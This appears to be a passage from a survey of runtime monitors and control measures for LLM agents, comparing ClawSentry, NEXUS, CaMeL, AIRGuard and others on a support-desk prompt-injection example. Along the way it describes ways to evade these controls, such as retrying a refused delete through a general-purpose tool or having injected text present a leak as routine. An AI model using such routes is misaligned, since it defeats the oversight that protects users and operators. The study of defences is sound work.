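Even good rules can let through a request like the one from the contractor at tenant 17 who asks for invoices. The contractor is a real contact, so the recipient is valid. If the employee has asked the agent to answer the ticket with the relevant invoice, the policy also has to allow the read, and both calls pass.

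### Memory across calls

Suppose the runtime refuses an agent's call to `delete_account` for tenant 17, and the agent then tries to delete the same account through the general-purpose `crm_request`. Checked against a list of permitted tools, these are one forbidden call followed by one permitted call. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) translates each call into an effect, which includes the capability it uses and the target it acts on. This connects the two calls, since both would delete tenant 17's account.

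ClawSentry records the effects it has denied during a session and compares each new call with them. Fixed rules handle exact repeats and recognisable destructive effects. For less certain matches, an LLM judges only whether the new call continues something that ClawSentry refused or held earlier. If it does, a read-only reviewing agent investigates, and ClawSentry's own policy decides the outcome.

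This would help the support agent after a refusal. But the memory has nothing to compare until ClawSentry denies or holds something, so it adds no scrutiny to an attack that goes directly to `send_reply`.

The evidence that the memory itself helps is weak. Attacks succeeded in 12.73% of test runs with the whole system running and in 19.30% without the memory. These percentages match 7 successes in 55 runs and 11 in 57, and chance could easily produce a difference of four attacks. Task success was 25.45% with the memory and 29.82% without it, which is too small a difference to show that the memory lowers task success.

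ClawSentry as a whole has stronger support. It was tested on third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Across five combinations of agent software and model, attacks succeeded between 33.5% and 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and between 9.1% and 15.0% with it. Much of the protection probably comes from inspecting packages before their first use, because attack success rose to 23.73% without that step.

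With harmless packages, agents using ClawSentry completed 98.7% of their tasks. With poisoned packages, their task success was 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points lower than that of unprotected agents. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmarks as independent of ClawSentry, but several of them also wrote the benchmark that produced these attack figures. They acknowledge that none of the attacks was designed with knowledge of ClawSentry's rules.

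*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a broader memory, tracking which sensitive items the agent has exposed, the permissions it has accumulated, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost. In principle, this could reveal the contractor's attack, since the agent reads private invoices before it sends a message.

NEXUS checks a structured plan before any tool runs. Nine rules and a scan of the arguments assign a severity to each problem, while a statistical model estimates the plan's risk from features such as its length and the number of steps it can't undo. The response depends on both:

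| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem and a risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical problem and a lower risk score | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity problem, but no critical one | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity problem, but nothing worse | Return the plan for revision |
| None of these problems and a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
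| None of these problems and a lower risk score | Allow |

Without the session memory, NEXUS does poorly on attacks that build up over several steps, with an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of dangerous plans detected. A monitor that raised no false alarms but caught only one dangerous plan in three would get the same score. The memory improves the result on 120 sessions that the researchers wrote, but they haven't validated it on naturally occurring sessions.

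Hossain and colleagues also identify a limit when harmful and harmless requests use the same tools, and more memory wouldn't necessarily remove it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark where this overlap is common, NEXUS scored 0.591, the same as its fixed rules alone. For example, if an employee often reads an invoice and then sends a reply, a record of those two steps doesn't show whether a given reply is improper.

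### Tracking where data came from

To detect the contractor's attack, it helps to know that the reply's text came from an invoice and that the contractor is not allowed to see invoices. Data-flow tracking records where each value came from and checks that origin before the value is sent out.

CaMeL, a design that several recent studies test, does this by splitting the agent in two. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, a planning model writes a program that determines which tools run and in what order. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data but can't affect that order. For a refund question, and with an extra tool for looking up contacts, the program might be:

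```
tickets = search_tickets(tenant_id=17)
answer  = quarantined("Draft an answer to the refund question", tickets)
contact = get_contact(tenant_id=17)
send_reply(to=contact.email, body=answer)
```

The planning model writes these lines from the employee's request, before the system reads the ticket. The hidden paragraph can change the draft, but it can't add a call to `read_invoice` or replace the address in the last line.

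CaMeL also applies security policies to the origin of each argument. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) configured it so that values such as a payment's recipient or amount must come from trusted fields. This required writing policies for the paper's own tools and deciding which fields of each tool's result to trust. On the support desk, the email address in a customer record might be trusted, while the body of a ticket would not be.

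A second kind of policy would restrict who can see private data. If the employee did ask for an invoice, the system could mark its contents as visible only to tenant 17's finance staff and refuse to send those contents to the contractor. This works only if somebody has recorded who the finance staff are and any summary a model writes of the invoice carries the same mark.

CaMeL was another of the three defences that did well in *AutoDojo*. Ma and colleagues used its original implementation and policies, which makes this a fairer independent test than one of a reimplementation.

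Planning in advance works poorly when a task depends on what the agent finds. If an employee asks the agent to "do what the customer needs", the planning model can't write the program until somebody reads the ticket. On a benchmark of such tasks, *AgentDyn* (2026) reports 0.00 for CaMeL on every measure with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those measures probably include task completion as well as attack success, in which case CaMeL stopped the attacks but completed none of the tasks. Shi and colleagues, who built a rival system, also object that CaMeL reduces task success and requires changes inside the agent.

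CaMeL still allows some harm. The quarantined model may treat a false statement in the ticket as true, such as a claim that a manager approved the refund, and include it in the draft. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that CaMeL also depends on its tools working as described. CaMeL therefore does not protect against a faulty tool server that returns another tenant's records under tenant 17's name.

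### Checking whether a call follows from the task

A value from a trusted source can still appear in a call that nobody requested. If the employee asks only for a summary of the open tickets, a reply to tenant 17's verified contact is out of scope, even if the address comes from a trusted source. Surapani and colleagues describe two separate records that a decision needs, one of where information came from and one of who delegated authority to whom.

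*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) builds its monitor around that second record. Each grant of authority specifies who issued it, which agent holds it, which targets it covers, which kinds of action it allows and when it expires. The user or a trusted policy can issue authority, but a web page or tool result can't. Each step the agent takes can narrow the authority for the task but never widen it.

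The employee's grant for the summary might cover reading tenant 17's open tickets until the request is complete. The hidden paragraph may contain a claim that company policy requires a copy for the auditors, but a ticket can't authorize anything, so the grant still doesn't cover sending data.

AIRGuard compares each proposed action and its expected effect with the current grant. It also estimates the risk of sensitive actions, and this estimate can make the response stricter but can't authorise an action that the grant doesn't cover. AIRGuard can respond by allowing or logging the action, asking the user, running the action in isolation or blocking it. It also keeps a log of earlier actions, which helps it detect sequences such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network.

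AIRGuard was tested against 91 attacks on agents in shared workspaces. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.3% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 5.5% with AIRGuard. With GPT-5.3-codex, 9.9% succeeded with AIRGuard, compared with 25.3% and 26.4% under two other defences, ARGUS and MELON. In another benchmark, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38 of 50 legitimate tasks with AIRGuard, 26 with ARGUS and 21 with MELON. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks, so they didn't adapt to AIRGuard.

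Some monitors, such as TaskShield, instead ask an LLM whether a call fits the user's task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* warns that an attacker who adapts to the defence can mislead the checking model too. For example, the hidden paragraph could describe the reply to a stranger as a routine step in verifying the refund.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested that kind of attack on Tool-Guard, its own defence against malicious tool descriptions. The attacks included claims that the harmful step matched the user's intent or that a suspicious account number was legitimate, and none succeeded. Two automated methods that refine an attack over repeated attempts had very low success rates. These results are encouraging, but builders may not think of every way to attack their own system. There is outside evidence for DRIFT, the third defence that did well in *AutoDojo*,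 which plans a sequence of tool calls and has an LLM check whether each action follows the plan.

Limiting what the checking model reads makes it harder to mislead. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a second model reviews only the calls the plan has flagged. It receives the request, the plan, the flagged call and the earlier calls, but not the text the tools returned. Under the strictest plan, it released 23 of 73 flagged honest calls and only 1 of 238 flagged malicious ones. A typical review took 3.6 seconds. An attacker can still reach this model through a call's arguments, and the study didn't test text written to persuade it.

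All these checks assume that the request came from the right person. If somebody takes over the employee's session and asks for tenant 17's invoices, sending them is the requested task. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the plan check detected 76.2% of calls caused by prompt injection but 5.3% of the intruder's calls in simulated takeovers, about what random guessing would achieve. A detector that compared sessions with the user's past habits caught 24.2% of the takeover calls and 7.2% of the injected ones.

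### What the simple counters keep in their favour

The two counters need only a list lookup and a comparison of two tenant IDs. Argument rules can be almost as fast, since the plan check takes about 6 microseconds per call, but someone has to write the plan or policy first. Model reviews take much longer. ClawSentry limits them by sending only doubtful cases to its models, but it made 1,150 model requests for 8,310 events.

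A counted event also has a clear meaning. When the runtime records a call for tenant 23 in a session for tenant 17, an investigator can verify both numbers in a reliable log. A NEXUS risk score of 0.72 is harder to explain, and a different version of the statistical model might give the same plan a different score. The result of a task check can also change because the LLM wrote a slightly different plan.

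The counters also don't depend on a second model that an attacker could mislead. The hidden paragraph may cause the agent to request `delete_account`, but no wording in the ticket can add that tool to a fixed list. Progent's rules and LEANGUARD's compiled policies share this advantage while they stay fixed. Progent loses some of it when an LLM that has read the ticket proposes new rules that nobody reviews.

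The counters can also support the more complicated signals. A memory like ClawSentry's can compare a refused call to `delete_account` with the later `crm_request`. After a tenant mismatch, the runtime can ask the employee a specific question, which is easier to answer than whether the agent's whole plan looks suspicious.
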